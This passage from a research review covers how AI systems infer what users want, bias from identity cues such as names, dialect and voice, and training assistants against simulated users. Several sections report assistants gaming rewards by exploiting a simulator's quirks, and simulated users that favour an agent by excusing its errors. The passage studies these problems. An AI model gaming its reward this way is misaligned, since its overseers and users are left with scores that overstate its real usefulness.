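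Log-concavity rules out actions that become less likely as θ rises and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where moving up is best when θ is low or high but not when it is in between. Conversation probably contains many such cases. For example, a cheerful user in a hurry and a furious one may both write "just the shortcut", while a mildly irritated one may explain what went wrong.

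They also tested the relationship on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They collected games from 10 people, trained a program to imitate them, and tried to infer the pad's position from the imitator's behaviour. The people often crashed because they misjudged gravity, so inferring their target with a model of near-perfect players gave wrong answers. As the researchers made the assumed model more like the imitator, the inferred position became more accurate. They could measure this accuracy because they had placed the pad themselves, but nobody sets a real user's preferences, so inferences about those can't be checked the same way.

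Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to both assumptions and to the measure of error. They argue that usually many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, and that nobody has shown that log-concavity is common. The distance between two sets of numbers can also be misleading, because values of +0.01 and −0.01 for brevity are very close but lead to opposite replies. Skalse and Abate therefore compare how two reward functions rank the possible courses of action.

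By that measure, no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward is safe from small errors, because a tiny difference in behaviour can go with a completely different ranking. For example, when a user is almost indifferent to length, a slight preference for short answers produces nearly the same behaviour as a slight preference for long ones. Confusing the two counts as a serious mistake by this measure, but such a user would barely mind, so the result is somewhat less alarming than it sounds.

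Misjudging how strictly people follow their preferences is harmless by this measure. The 90 and 10 percent figures in the terse-message example contain this error, because they overstate how consistent users are. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, a program that makes this error but knows a person's behaviour fully would still rank the person's preferences correctly. An assistant that has read only three messages lacks that information, and the error gives it misplaced confidence.

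All these results concern a program that explicitly inverts a model of behaviour. They apply fairly well to systems such as LAIP, but an ordinary assistant may not work that way. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for such reasoning inside Google's Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters. The model recommended flights to a simulated user over five rounds and saw which flight the user preferred after each round. The original model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as chance. A version trained on users' true choices agreed 69 percent of the time, and a version trained to copy the ideal assistant's recommendations agreed 84 percent.

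The researchers could read beliefs about the user from the activations of both trained versions but not from those of the original. When they altered these beliefs in the version trained on the ideal assistant, its recommendations partly changed, so the theorems are more relevant to a model after such training than before. But both trained versions put more probability on their top choice than the ideal assistant did. The simulated users nearly always chose the flight that suited them best, so the study can't show how well either version would interpret people who choose badly.

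### Mistaking a bias for random error

Many programs assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what they value most but make random mistakes. Real mistakes, though, are often biased in one direction. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and had a program infer what they wanted. When the program assumed these people were noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than its prior, the estimate it had before observing their behaviour.

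The terse-message example has the same result. If we score each conclusion with the same logarithmic penalty as in text prediction, someone who ignores the message and says 50 percent gets a penalty of 0.69. Reading one message with the correct rates lowers the average penalty to 0.67, but reading it with the simulator's rates raises it to 0.98. After three messages, the average penalty is 0.64 with the correct rates and 1.13 with the simulator's.

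Short-sightedness shows how the mistake arises in their study. A simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead takes a small nearby reward because the large one is too far away to notice. The program assumes the person has seen both rewards, so it infers that the large one can't be worth much more to them than the small one. In many cases, the program did much better with the right type of bias than with noisy rationality, even if it was wrong about how strong the bias was.

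Biased behaviour can even reveal more about what a person wants than rational behaviour. In one driving simulation, a program had to infer which of four sets of preferences a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching this driver removed about half of the program's uncertainty, but the program had to model the driver as short-sighted. The researchers chose the bias in these simulations, whereas a language model would have to recognize a real user's bias from a few messages.

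### Options the person never had

A choice is evidence about a person's preferences only relative to what else they could have chosen. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf, but the shopper never notices it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

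The researchers simulated people crossing a grid with patches of lava, and varied which routes the person could choose and which routes the robot thought the person could choose. They compared the robot's later performance with how it would have done had it known the person's real options. When the best route was among both the real options and the ones the robot assumed, the robot's errors about the options made little difference on average. Sometimes an error helped, because it happened to make the robot more confident of the truth.

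The results were worst, with an average loss of 2.06, when the best route was only on the robot's list and the person also had routes missing from that list. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's list included everything the person could do. In one case, the person had only bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred long routes with more lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since this makes the worst case less likely. But they drew most of the lists at random, and what real people overlook is unlikely to be random.

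An assistant can make this mistake with a terse message. Suppose a user typing with one thumb on a crowded train can manage only a few words. They would write tersely whatever kind of answer they wanted, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the correct probability stays at 50 percent. An assistant that assumes the user could easily have written a paragraph raises it to 60 percent after one message and 77 percent after three, even if its rates are correct for users in general. The messages don't show that the user is on a train, so the assistant can't correct the mistake by simulating more users who are free to write at length.

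## What assistants infer about users from identity cues

An assistant often has evidence about a user beyond the wording of one message, such as a name, a dialect, a voice or a record of earlier conversations. Researchers call it implicit personalization when a model uses such a cue to the user's identity to change its answer without being asked to. For example, two people with the same experience might ask what salary to request for the same job and get different figures because one of them had been chatting about luxury travel.

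### Three steps that can fail

An assistant that interprets people through their groups has to guess the user's group, estimate what members of that group want, and decide whether to act on the estimate. If the cue matters only through the group, the first two steps combine like this:

P(wants X | cue) = P(in group | cue) × P(wants X | in group) + P(not in group | cue) × P(wants X | not in group)

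Suppose a user mentions grandchildren, and the assistant has to judge whether they want technical terms explained. In this invented example, 50 percent of users over 65 want explanations, and 40 percent of younger users do. If the assistant is 80 percent sure the user is over 65, it estimates a 48 percent chance that they want explanations. If it should have been only 30 percent sure, the correct estimate is 43 percent, so the error about age adds 5 points. But if the assistant also assumes that 90 percent of older users want explanations, its estimate rises to 80 percent, and the same error about age accounts for 25 of those points. Misjudging a user's group therefore causes larger errors when a model exaggerates the differences between groups, as many did in the survey studies.

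A correct estimate about a user can still be irrelevant to their request. For example, a tenant's age doesn't affect whether a landlord may keep a deposit. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) treats whether information is relevant as a separate decision. In one of its prompts, the model marks each earlier conversation "Apply" or "Suppress" before answering, depending on whether the preferences in it matter for the current request.

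A cue can also change the answer without any of these steps. Text about luxury travel tends to mention larger sums of money, so a model might suggest a higher salary when a user mentions it, without estimating anything about the user. Correcting the model's beliefs about groups wouldn't remove this effect.

### Inferred politics in ChatGPT

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT (GPT-4o) four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They entered the opinions as custom instructions, which apply to every chat, or discussed them with ChatGPT until it saved them to its memory. They then opened new chats and asked eight questions that weren't directly about those topics.

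The answers followed the politics that the opinions implied. Answers to the Republican persona mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and answers to the Democratic persona mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. Memory and custom instructions had similar effects.

Four such opinions are strong evidence of how an American votes, so the guess about the group was reasonable. The next step is doubtful, because a person who opposes abortion may still want to hear about the global side of an issue. The experiment can't show whether the answers suited anyone, since the researchers wrote the personas and gave them no other views. The study was also small and qualitative, and the system's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

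### The same group through different cues

Two studies from January 2026 tested whether it matters which cue tells a model a user's demographic group. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether something was illegal. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The cue was a first name, an explicit label such as "User is a Black male", a real person's earlier conversation with a chatbot, or a version of the question in African American Vernacular English.

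For each question, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. The type of cue mattered more to these shifts than the group it pointed to. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while the shifts for the same group correlated at only about 0.66 across different types of cue.

Changing the cue could even reverse the difference between racial groups. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Black users got the more favourable answers with one cue and the less favourable answers with another, by more than chance would explain. Many of these differences were small, and with names or conversations the two groups were often nearly equal. Still, 32 percent of the time, a test using only one cue would have found a racial difference in the opposite direction from the majority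 of cues.

One reason is that the models seldom guessed the group unless the prompt stated it. When asked for the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99.3 percent of the prompts that explicitly labeled the user as Black, but for 9.7 percent of those written in dialect and 9 to 36 percent of those with a name, depending on the list of names. When the cue was an earlier conversation, the figure was below 2 percent for every model. GPT-5.2 recommended a salary about $1,240 higher when it took the user to be Black than when it took the user to be White. Beyond that, the race that the cue was meant to signal had no clear effect.

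However, the small model OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, even though dialect changed its answers more than the other models'. Some feature of the wording must have affected the answers directly. The prompt's reading level, for example, predicted the answers in all nine combinations.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six identity cues on seven models. It tested for differences by age, gender and race on eight tasks, a total of 24 combinations. A name in the system prompt (the background text a developer gives the model) led to significant differences in one combination, real people's conversation histories in nine, and a user's explicit statement of their identity in 20. Only two of the nine patterns from real conversations also appeared with any other cue.

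In one task, the models judged who was at fault in disputes that people had posted on Reddit. They tended to match the Reddit community's verdict more often for Black users than for White users when the identity cue was a conversation history, and less often when it was an explicit statement. The histories are a weak basis for conclusions about race, though, because each group had only five and the researchers didn't control their topics.

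Weeber and colleagues report much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96. They compared the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question, whereas Tonneau and colleagues compared only the changes the cues caused.

### The topic as a stand-in for the user

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) examined which features of a conversation change the advice that follows. They used more than 34,000 conversations between real people and chatbots, with the people's self-reported demographic details, and added questions like those in the January studies.

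The differences between groups were small. Where they were significant, the recommended salaries for the two groups furthest apart differed by $360 on average, while those after two individual conversations could differ by $20,000. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 also had trouble inferring users' attributes from their conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common group on gender and English proficiency, but not on the other five attributes. On education, it scored 33 percent, while always guessing the most common group scored 60 percent.

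The topic predicted the advice better than the user's group did. The next table shows the average difference between the salaries Google's Gemma 3 recommended to two users.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds about $180 to the difference, and changing the group adds at most $14. Most of the difference remains even when the topic and group are the same, so either other details of the conversation must also matter or the topic categories are too coarse.

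Topics can still produce group differences, because groups talk about different things. Younger users discussed job searches more often, and those conversations led to lower salary recommendations. But including topic in the statistical model reduced the influence of demographic traits by only about 14 percent, so topic explains a modest part of those differences.

### Removing the effect inside a model

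*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) traced the effect in the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The study used pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user's turns contained hints of race, gender or age, such as a cultural reference or a hobby. Each ended with a request for five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was White did not change any model's recommendations.

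The researchers subtracted the activations for the neutral conversation from those for the one with hints. The larger this difference was, the more the films tended to change, with a correlation of up to 0.87. They then averaged the differences into a direction v for each trait and altered the activations h while the model answered:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

The product v · h measures how strongly the activations point in the direction v. Setting α to 1 removes that component exactly. At the highest setting, α = 5, the component is four times as strong in the opposite direction, so the largest effects come from reversing the signal as well as removing it.

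At that setting, the share of films associated with the user's race fell by 13 percentage points in one test on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, or about two thirds of a film per list. Altering a random direction had almost no effect. Telling a model to ignore demographics usually worked less well, and with Mistral 7B it sometimes made the recommendations more stereotypical. But the intervention was often imprecise. On Qwen3-8B, suppressing race also suppressed age, whereas on Mistral 7B the researchers could suppress gender without affecting race.

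This doesn't show that the models inferred who the user was first. Yan and colleagues point out that the hints also carry a topic, and a model may simply have continued that topic. GPT-4o also wrote all the conversations and decided which films went with which group. A human annotator agreed with 80 percent of a sample of those labels, but the same stereotype could still have shaped both the conversations and the labels.

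*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) offers some evidence that recognising a group and stereotyping it are separate processes. When Shan and Mueller switched off internal features in Gemma 2 linked to stereotypes about race, gender and professions, the model stereotyped less but could still tell which group a name belonged to. A similar intervention on education made the bias worse.

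### Hearing who is speaking

A voice reveals more than text does. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that accept speech. In one test, the models chose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation without being asked to consider the speaker. In another, they were explicitly told to tailor their answers, for instance by choosing between otherwise identical men's and women's razors.

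The results for elderly speakers show why it helps to separate the steps. All figures are percentages, and a balanced result would be 50 percent stereotypical choices.

| Model | Recognised elderly speakers | Stereotypical choices, voice only | Stereotypical choices, age also stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio | 96.3 | 60.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1 | 53.1 | 85.3 |
| Voxtral | 13.4 | 48.8 | 75.7 |
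| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0 | 44.3 | 54.2 |

Voxtral seemed fair partly because it couldn't detect from the voice that the speaker was old. Qwen3-Omni could, but the voice hardly affected its choices until the prompt also stated the speaker's age.

Recognizing a speaker's identity didn't guarantee useful personalization either. The models identified male voices 83 percent of the time on average, yet chose the men's product for them only 51 percent of the time. When the prompt stated the speaker's gender, every model personalized accurately, but stereotypical choices also became more common. Across the eight models, those that stereotyped less by gender also tended to personalize less when asked. The pattern for age was similar but weaker.

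Eight models are too few to establish a general trade-off, and a model could in principle do well on both tests by using the speaker's gender only on request. Choosing the right razor is also a very limited form of personalization. Most likely, some models make little use of the voice in either test, which lowers both scores.

### Compared with the survey errors

A model's errors are most like the survey errors when it has an explicit label, which it then treats as a stand-in for the person. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, for example, political views explained far more of the variation in answers than they do among real people. The speech models also made more stereotypical choices when the prompt stated the speaker's age or gender.

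*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying both sides. Seven models answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey for each of 1,000 participants. They answered with no information about the person, with a demographic profile, or after a conversation in which the "user" asked for career or investment advice.

When given a profile, GPT-5.1 produced answers that were closer to the centre of the person's group than the person's own answers in 81 percent of cases. Another real member of the group would be closer about half the time. The best guess from a few demographic facts also lies near the group's centre, so this isn't necessarily a fault. After a conversation, the figure fell to 32 percent.

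Despite this apparent improvement, the answers didn't match the participant's more closely. GPT-5.1's answers correlated with the participant's at 0.58 with no information, 0.61 with a profile, and 0.54 or 0.57 after a conversation. The correlation is fairly high even with no information because a model can predict many answers by knowing which ones are common. GPT-5 had written the conversations from the profiles, so most of the individual details in them were probably invented.

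Survey errors are a better guide to how an assistant treats a user whose profile states their age or politics than to how it treats a user whose group is unstated. A persona prompt states the group, so a survey simulation usually can't misidentify it. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes an exception, in which mistakes in extracting people's demographics led to the wrong personas and worse simulations. An assistant that knows only a name or a past conversation often makes no usable guess about the user's group, and the resulting group differences can be small or run in the opposite direction.

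Models make many mistakes about users that have nothing to do with groups. In the test by Sun and colleagues, an average of 10.5 percent of the models' claims about invented users were stereotypes, and 31.1 percent had no basis in the facts given.

### Real conversations and model-written ones

Model-written conversations can contain the very error being studied. If a simulator makes every older user mention a pension, an assistant with the same stereotype will identify older users easily and appear perceptive. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models inferred demographics accurately from synthetic conversations. Kimi, by contrast, did poorly on real ones.

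| Study | Source of the identity cues |
|---|---|
| Karadal and Keküllüoğlu | Opinions written by the researchers |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Real conversations, names, labels, and dialect written by GPT-5 nano |
| Weeber and colleagues | Real and model-written conversations, names and labels |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues | Real conversations |
| Yan and colleagues | Conversations written by GPT-4o |
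| Ambilduke and colleagues | Synthetic voices and labels |
| Zhong and colleagues | Real survey profiles, 2,000 model-written conversations and 80 real ones |

Even the studies that used real conversations added questions the users hadn't asked. They show that a cue changed the answer, but they can't show whether the model misread what the user wanted.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures both errors in simulated people and errors about real users in the same model and for the same groups. Zhong and colleagues compared simulated answers with real ones, but for their 80 real conversations they measured only how far the answers were from the group's centre, not whether the answers were right about the user.

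*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 ChatGPT users to judge 215 inferences that a research tool had drawn from their own chat histories. They were more often curious than distressed, and felt uncomfortable mainly when an inference misrepresented them or when they didn't expect the system to use it. But ChatGPT may never have made these inferences, and the researchers didn't simulate the participants. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalization over time, covers only traits that users had stated, and calls the lack of evidence on inferred traits "an important gap".

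Theory suggests that a model's errors in simulating people carry over to how it interprets users, and the two kinds of error resemble each other, but nobody appears to have measured the link directly. The errors probably don't carry over for every cue, since a model that doesn't connect a name with a group won't apply its mistaken picture of that group to the user.

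## Training and testing assistants on simulated users

Developers often train assistants with a user simulator, a language model that plays the human side, because recruiting people for thousands of practice conversations is slow and expensive. They also use simulators to test finished assistants. If simulated users differ from real ones, the assistant may learn habits that only work with simulated users, and testing it with the same simulator won't reveal the problem.

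### The training loop

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form of this training. The simulator starts with an intent, a short summary of what the user wants, such as finding out how to undo a change in a spreadsheet. It writes a message, the assistant replies, and the two continue for up to five exchanges. The assistant never sees the intent and has to infer it. Two judge models then read the conversation and the intent, and each gives a score from 0 to 10. The assistant's reward is the average of the two scores.

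Reinforcement learning uses this reward to adjust the assistant. The algorithm runs several conversations on the same task and compares their rewards. It makes the replies in conversations with above-average rewards more likely and those in conversations with below-average rewards less likely. Training continues until the average reward stops rising.

A mistaken belief about people can enter this loop through the user, the assistant and the judge. In the earlier example, a model that expected contented people to say "please" apologised to a terse user and, as the judge, approved of the apology. If that model also plays the user in training, it writes "just the shortcut" without a "please" only when playing someone annoyed. Replacing the judge then wouldn't help much, because every simulated user who leaves out "please" really is annoyed, which makes the apology correct within the simulation.

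In practice, one model or model family often fills several of these roles. Suh and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen models for the simulators, the assistant and one of the two judges, and the Qwen judge had also written the intents. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a conversation benchmark, requires the simulator, the judge and the tested model to come from different families, yet it uses one Gemini model as both simulator and main judge. It repeats the judging with a DeepSeek model to check how much this matters.

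### Changing only the simulator

Suh and colleagues trained several copies of one assistant, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. The judges and scoring rules stayed the same, and only the simulator varied. All four main simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

Three of them were role-players, which were models prompted to act as a human user who makes vague requests, puts in little effort and occasionally makes mistakes. The simplest role-player wrote every user message itself. The second took its opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots. The third also received a random persona, such as an impatient user. The researchers instead fine-tuned the fourth simulator on the users' side of about 270,000 WildChat conversations to predict what a real person wrote next.

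The researchers then recruited 283 people to work on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each participant saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better one each time.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simplest role-player, against the initial assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9 |
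| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the initial assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the one trained with the simplest role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1 |

Training with the simplest role-playing simulator greatly increased the assistant's reward, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. Training with the fine-tuned simulator did improve the assistant modestly.

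Besides fine-tuning, these two simulators differed in how their conversations began: the simplest role-player invented its opening messages, while the fine-tuned simulator started from real ones. The human study didn't include the assistants trained with the other two role-players, so it can't show how much the real openings contributed.

WildBench is an automated test built from 1,024 real conversations that stop just before the assistant's last reply. The assistant writes that reply, and models from three other companies check it against a list of requirements. The assistants trained with the three role-players won 55.4, 59.9 and 61.3 percent of comparisons against the initial assistant, in order of the role-players' increasing realism. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4 percent. Real openings therefore helped, and fine-tuning helped too, since the fine-tuned simulator's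 assistant won 60.0 percent of comparisons against the assistant trained with real openings alone. WildBench takes its conversations from the same platform as the fine-tuning data, which may favour the fine-tuned simulator somewhat.

The gains were largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, where a good reply depends on what the user wants. In mathematics and coding, the difference between the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the one trained with the simplest role-player was too small to distinguish from chance.

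Larger role-players didn't help much. Assistants trained with persona role-players rebuilt on the newer Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, won 48.2 and 52.3 percent of the time against the assistant trained with the original role-player. Neither result differs clearly from 50 percent. The fine-tuned simulator did benefit from size, but mostly at the largest step. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no clear difference, while the assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter version won 56.8 percent of the time against the one trained with the 14-billion version. Size probably helped the fine-tuned simulator more because a bigger fine-tuned model learns the human data better, whereas a bigger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a person.

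Practice with role-players can help. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated training environments, reports that human tests confirmed the gains of UserRL, an earlier system that trained agents on simulated users. But UserRL's tasks, such as travel planning, have clearer goals than a personal statement does. Variety in the simulator's wording also matters. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a simulator whose wording hardly varied kept earning reward while its performance on a separate benchmark fell. Making the same simulator's wording more random prevented the decline.

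### Unfamiliar simulators

An assistant can earn a high reward by exploiting one simulator's quirks. To detect this, Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. These included a second fine-tuned simulator, built from later WildChat conversations, that was not used to train any assistant. The table gives the judges' average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

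| Simulator in the test | Initial assistant | Trained with the simplest role-player | Trained with the persona role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Persona role-player | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are harder to satisfy than others. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player scores about as high as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator in the first row, but almost 10 points lower in the last row. A developer who tested only with the simulator used for training would have missed the difference that people noticed.

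The test is better at ranking assistants than at measuring how much they improved. With the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the simplest role-player still scored 12 points higher than the initial assistant, although people saw no improvement. The tasks differed, but the gap may also come partly from the judges, which supplied the training reward as well as the test scores. An assistant that had learned to score well with them would keep that advantage with every simulator.

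Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea more widely in *MIMESIS*. They trained a simulator on human conversations, including some in which people had noted why they wrote each message. They also trained it to show 13 awkward habits, such as withholding the standard it will use to judge the result. An agent trained with this simulator scored higher with each of nine unfamiliar simulators than an agent trained with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the user, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. But all nine are language models, so an error they share would go unnoticed.

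### Real customers as a check

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tests simulators more directly, by comparing them with people in the same role. The study used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes flights or processes returns. It had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, and had 31 simulators play the same customers with the same agent.

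The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more cooperative. They gave their details early and rarely accused the agent of anything, while people wrote things like "This is ridiculous". When a conversation went badly, GPT-4o tended to politely suggest another approach. It changed strategy in 19.1 percent of turns, compared with 8.4 percent for people.

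Simulated users also gave the agent higher ratings afterwards than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55 percent of the scale's length for the agent's human-likeness and by 18 percent for its overall quality. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the task had succeeded.

The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of how closely its behaviour and ratings resembled people's. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Four simulators that other teams had fine-tuned for human-like behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2. One of these was UserLM, whose training method Suh and colleagues adopted for their own successful simulator.

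The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A simulated customer on τ-bench has to follow detailed instructions about orders and constraints. The agent succeeded less often with the fine-tuned simulators than with people, probably because the simulators followed those instructions badly. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which fine-tuned simulators often copy people better but are harder to adapt to new users or assistants. Prompting has problems too. When the researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to correct the faults they had found, some habits became more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

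The people in this study were also acting, and someone pretending to have lost a booking may be more patient than someone who has lost one. If so, the real gap is larger than the study found.

### Whose difficulties the simulation hides

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran each shop task from τ-bench five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. To cover a range of difficulty, they chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. Participants then played the customer on these tasks with the same agent.

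With American participants, the simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. The agent never completed the hardest tasks with simulated customers but completed them 30.8 percent of the time with people. On tasks it completed 60 percent of the time in simulation, its success rate with people was 39.0 percent.

Luck probably explains part of the first result. If an agent completes a task 20 percent of the time, it has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row. Some tasks at the hardest level may therefore have gone better on another attempt, even with simulated customers. Luck is a weaker explanation for the drop on moderate tasks, because three successes out of five could as easily understate the agent's true success rate as overstate it.

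The next table covers participants aged 18 to 34. The last column is the average difference, in percentage points, between simulated and real success across the six levels.

| Group | Success rate with people | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |

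The simulation matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English worst. Each group had only about 40 people, which gives roughly 27 conversations per level, so even a perfect simulator would show an average gap of about 5 points by chance. The order of India, Nigeria and Kenya is therefore uncertain.

The evidence for a dialect difference in the United States is stronger. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, though only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English.

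Seshadri and colleagues used the same simulated results for every group and didn't ask the simulator to write in any dialect. Because they chose equal numbers of tasks at each level of simulated success, simulated success averages 50 percent. That almost exactly matches the success rate for speakers of Standard American English but is about 11 percentage points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The study therefore shows that a generic simulated customer can hide one group's difficulties, but it didn't test how well a model would imitate that group.

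Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49 percent of the failures with simulated customers and 24 percent of those with people. Most failures with people began with something the customer did, such as misunderstanding the instructions or following only part of them. A developer who relied on the simulation might spend time fixing the agent's execution errors when real customers needed an agent that could handle confusion.

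### Drifting back into the assistant's manner

A simulator may start by sounding like a user and gradually revert to sounding like an assistant. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models began to lose their assigned instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One suggested cause is that the opening instruction receives less of the model's attention as the conversation gets longer.

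*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (September 2026) looked for this drift in models' internal activations, mainly those of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. The model reflected on each of 720 real conversations twice, once from the user's side and once from the assistant's. Subtracting the average activations for the assistant's side from those for the user's side gave a direction that represents the user's role. This direction pointed away from traits such as "accommodating" and "cooperative".

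Simulated conversations with more activation in this direction also resembled real users' conversations more closely (the correlation was 0.43, or 0.31 after accounting for message length). In 100 longer simulations, the activation fell as the conversation went on, with all four kinds of prompt the researchers tried.

This fits the idea that the model's assistant training gradually overrides the role it is playing. But the evidence is indirect, since a judge model scored the resemblance, and the correlation concerns whole conversations rather than changes between turns.

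Drift would make long practice conversations too easy, and Suh and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their assistants' scores stayed about the same however long they talked with a role-playing user. But scores fell as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator got longer, and fell faster for an assistant that had practised with a role-playing user.

Simulators also predict poorly when users will give up. For 735 real conversations, the unmodified Qwen model correctly predicted the turn at which the user gave up only 4.4 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so 10.7 percent of the time. A simulated user who stays too long gives the assistant chances to recover that a real user wouldn't.

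### Distribution shift or shared error

Suh and colleagues attribute the role-player's failure to distribution shift, a difference between the situations an assistant meets in training and those it meets in use. This shift can harm even an assistant that starts with an accurate picture of people, because the assistant will get too little practice with confused or impatient users or will learn that curtness always means annoyance.

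For an error to be shared, the assistant must also start with the same mistake as the simulator, so that practice confirms the mistake instead of correcting it. In Suh and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on real messages made the simulator more realistic and probably also less like the assistant, and either change could explain the better result. The two customer-service studies measured how simulators differ from people but didn't test whether an agent benefits from resembling its simulator.

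*Lost in Simulation* provides mild evidence against a simple advantage for agents whose simulated user runs on the same model. A GPT-4o agent completed 67.8 percent of the shop tasks when GPT-4o played the customer, but 75.9 percent when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Sonnet 4.5 is newer and may have seen the tasks in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching models.

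Current checks on simulators could easily miss a shared error. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, told a simulated user to favour one agent by excusing its errors and giving it warmer feedback. Four published methods of scoring simulators all failed to detect this. A simulator with the same misconceptions as an assistant might favour it without being told to, by excusing the errors it would make itself. Zhou and colleagues detected the favouritism by comparing the simulator's ranking of agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions. Their method worked almost perfectly when all the favoured agent's conversations were biased, but hardly better than chance when only a tenth were.

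### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could plant a known error and control which models have it. They would fine-tune one copy of a model on conversations in which contented people always say "please", and another on conversations with realistic rates. Either copy could serve as the simulator or as the starting point for the assistant, which gives four combinations. The reward would depend on whether the assistant recognised the mood written in the simulated user's intent, so it would not be affected by a judge model's biases.

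Real people would privately record their mood and then talk to the trained assistants. The table shows invented results for contented people who write tersely.

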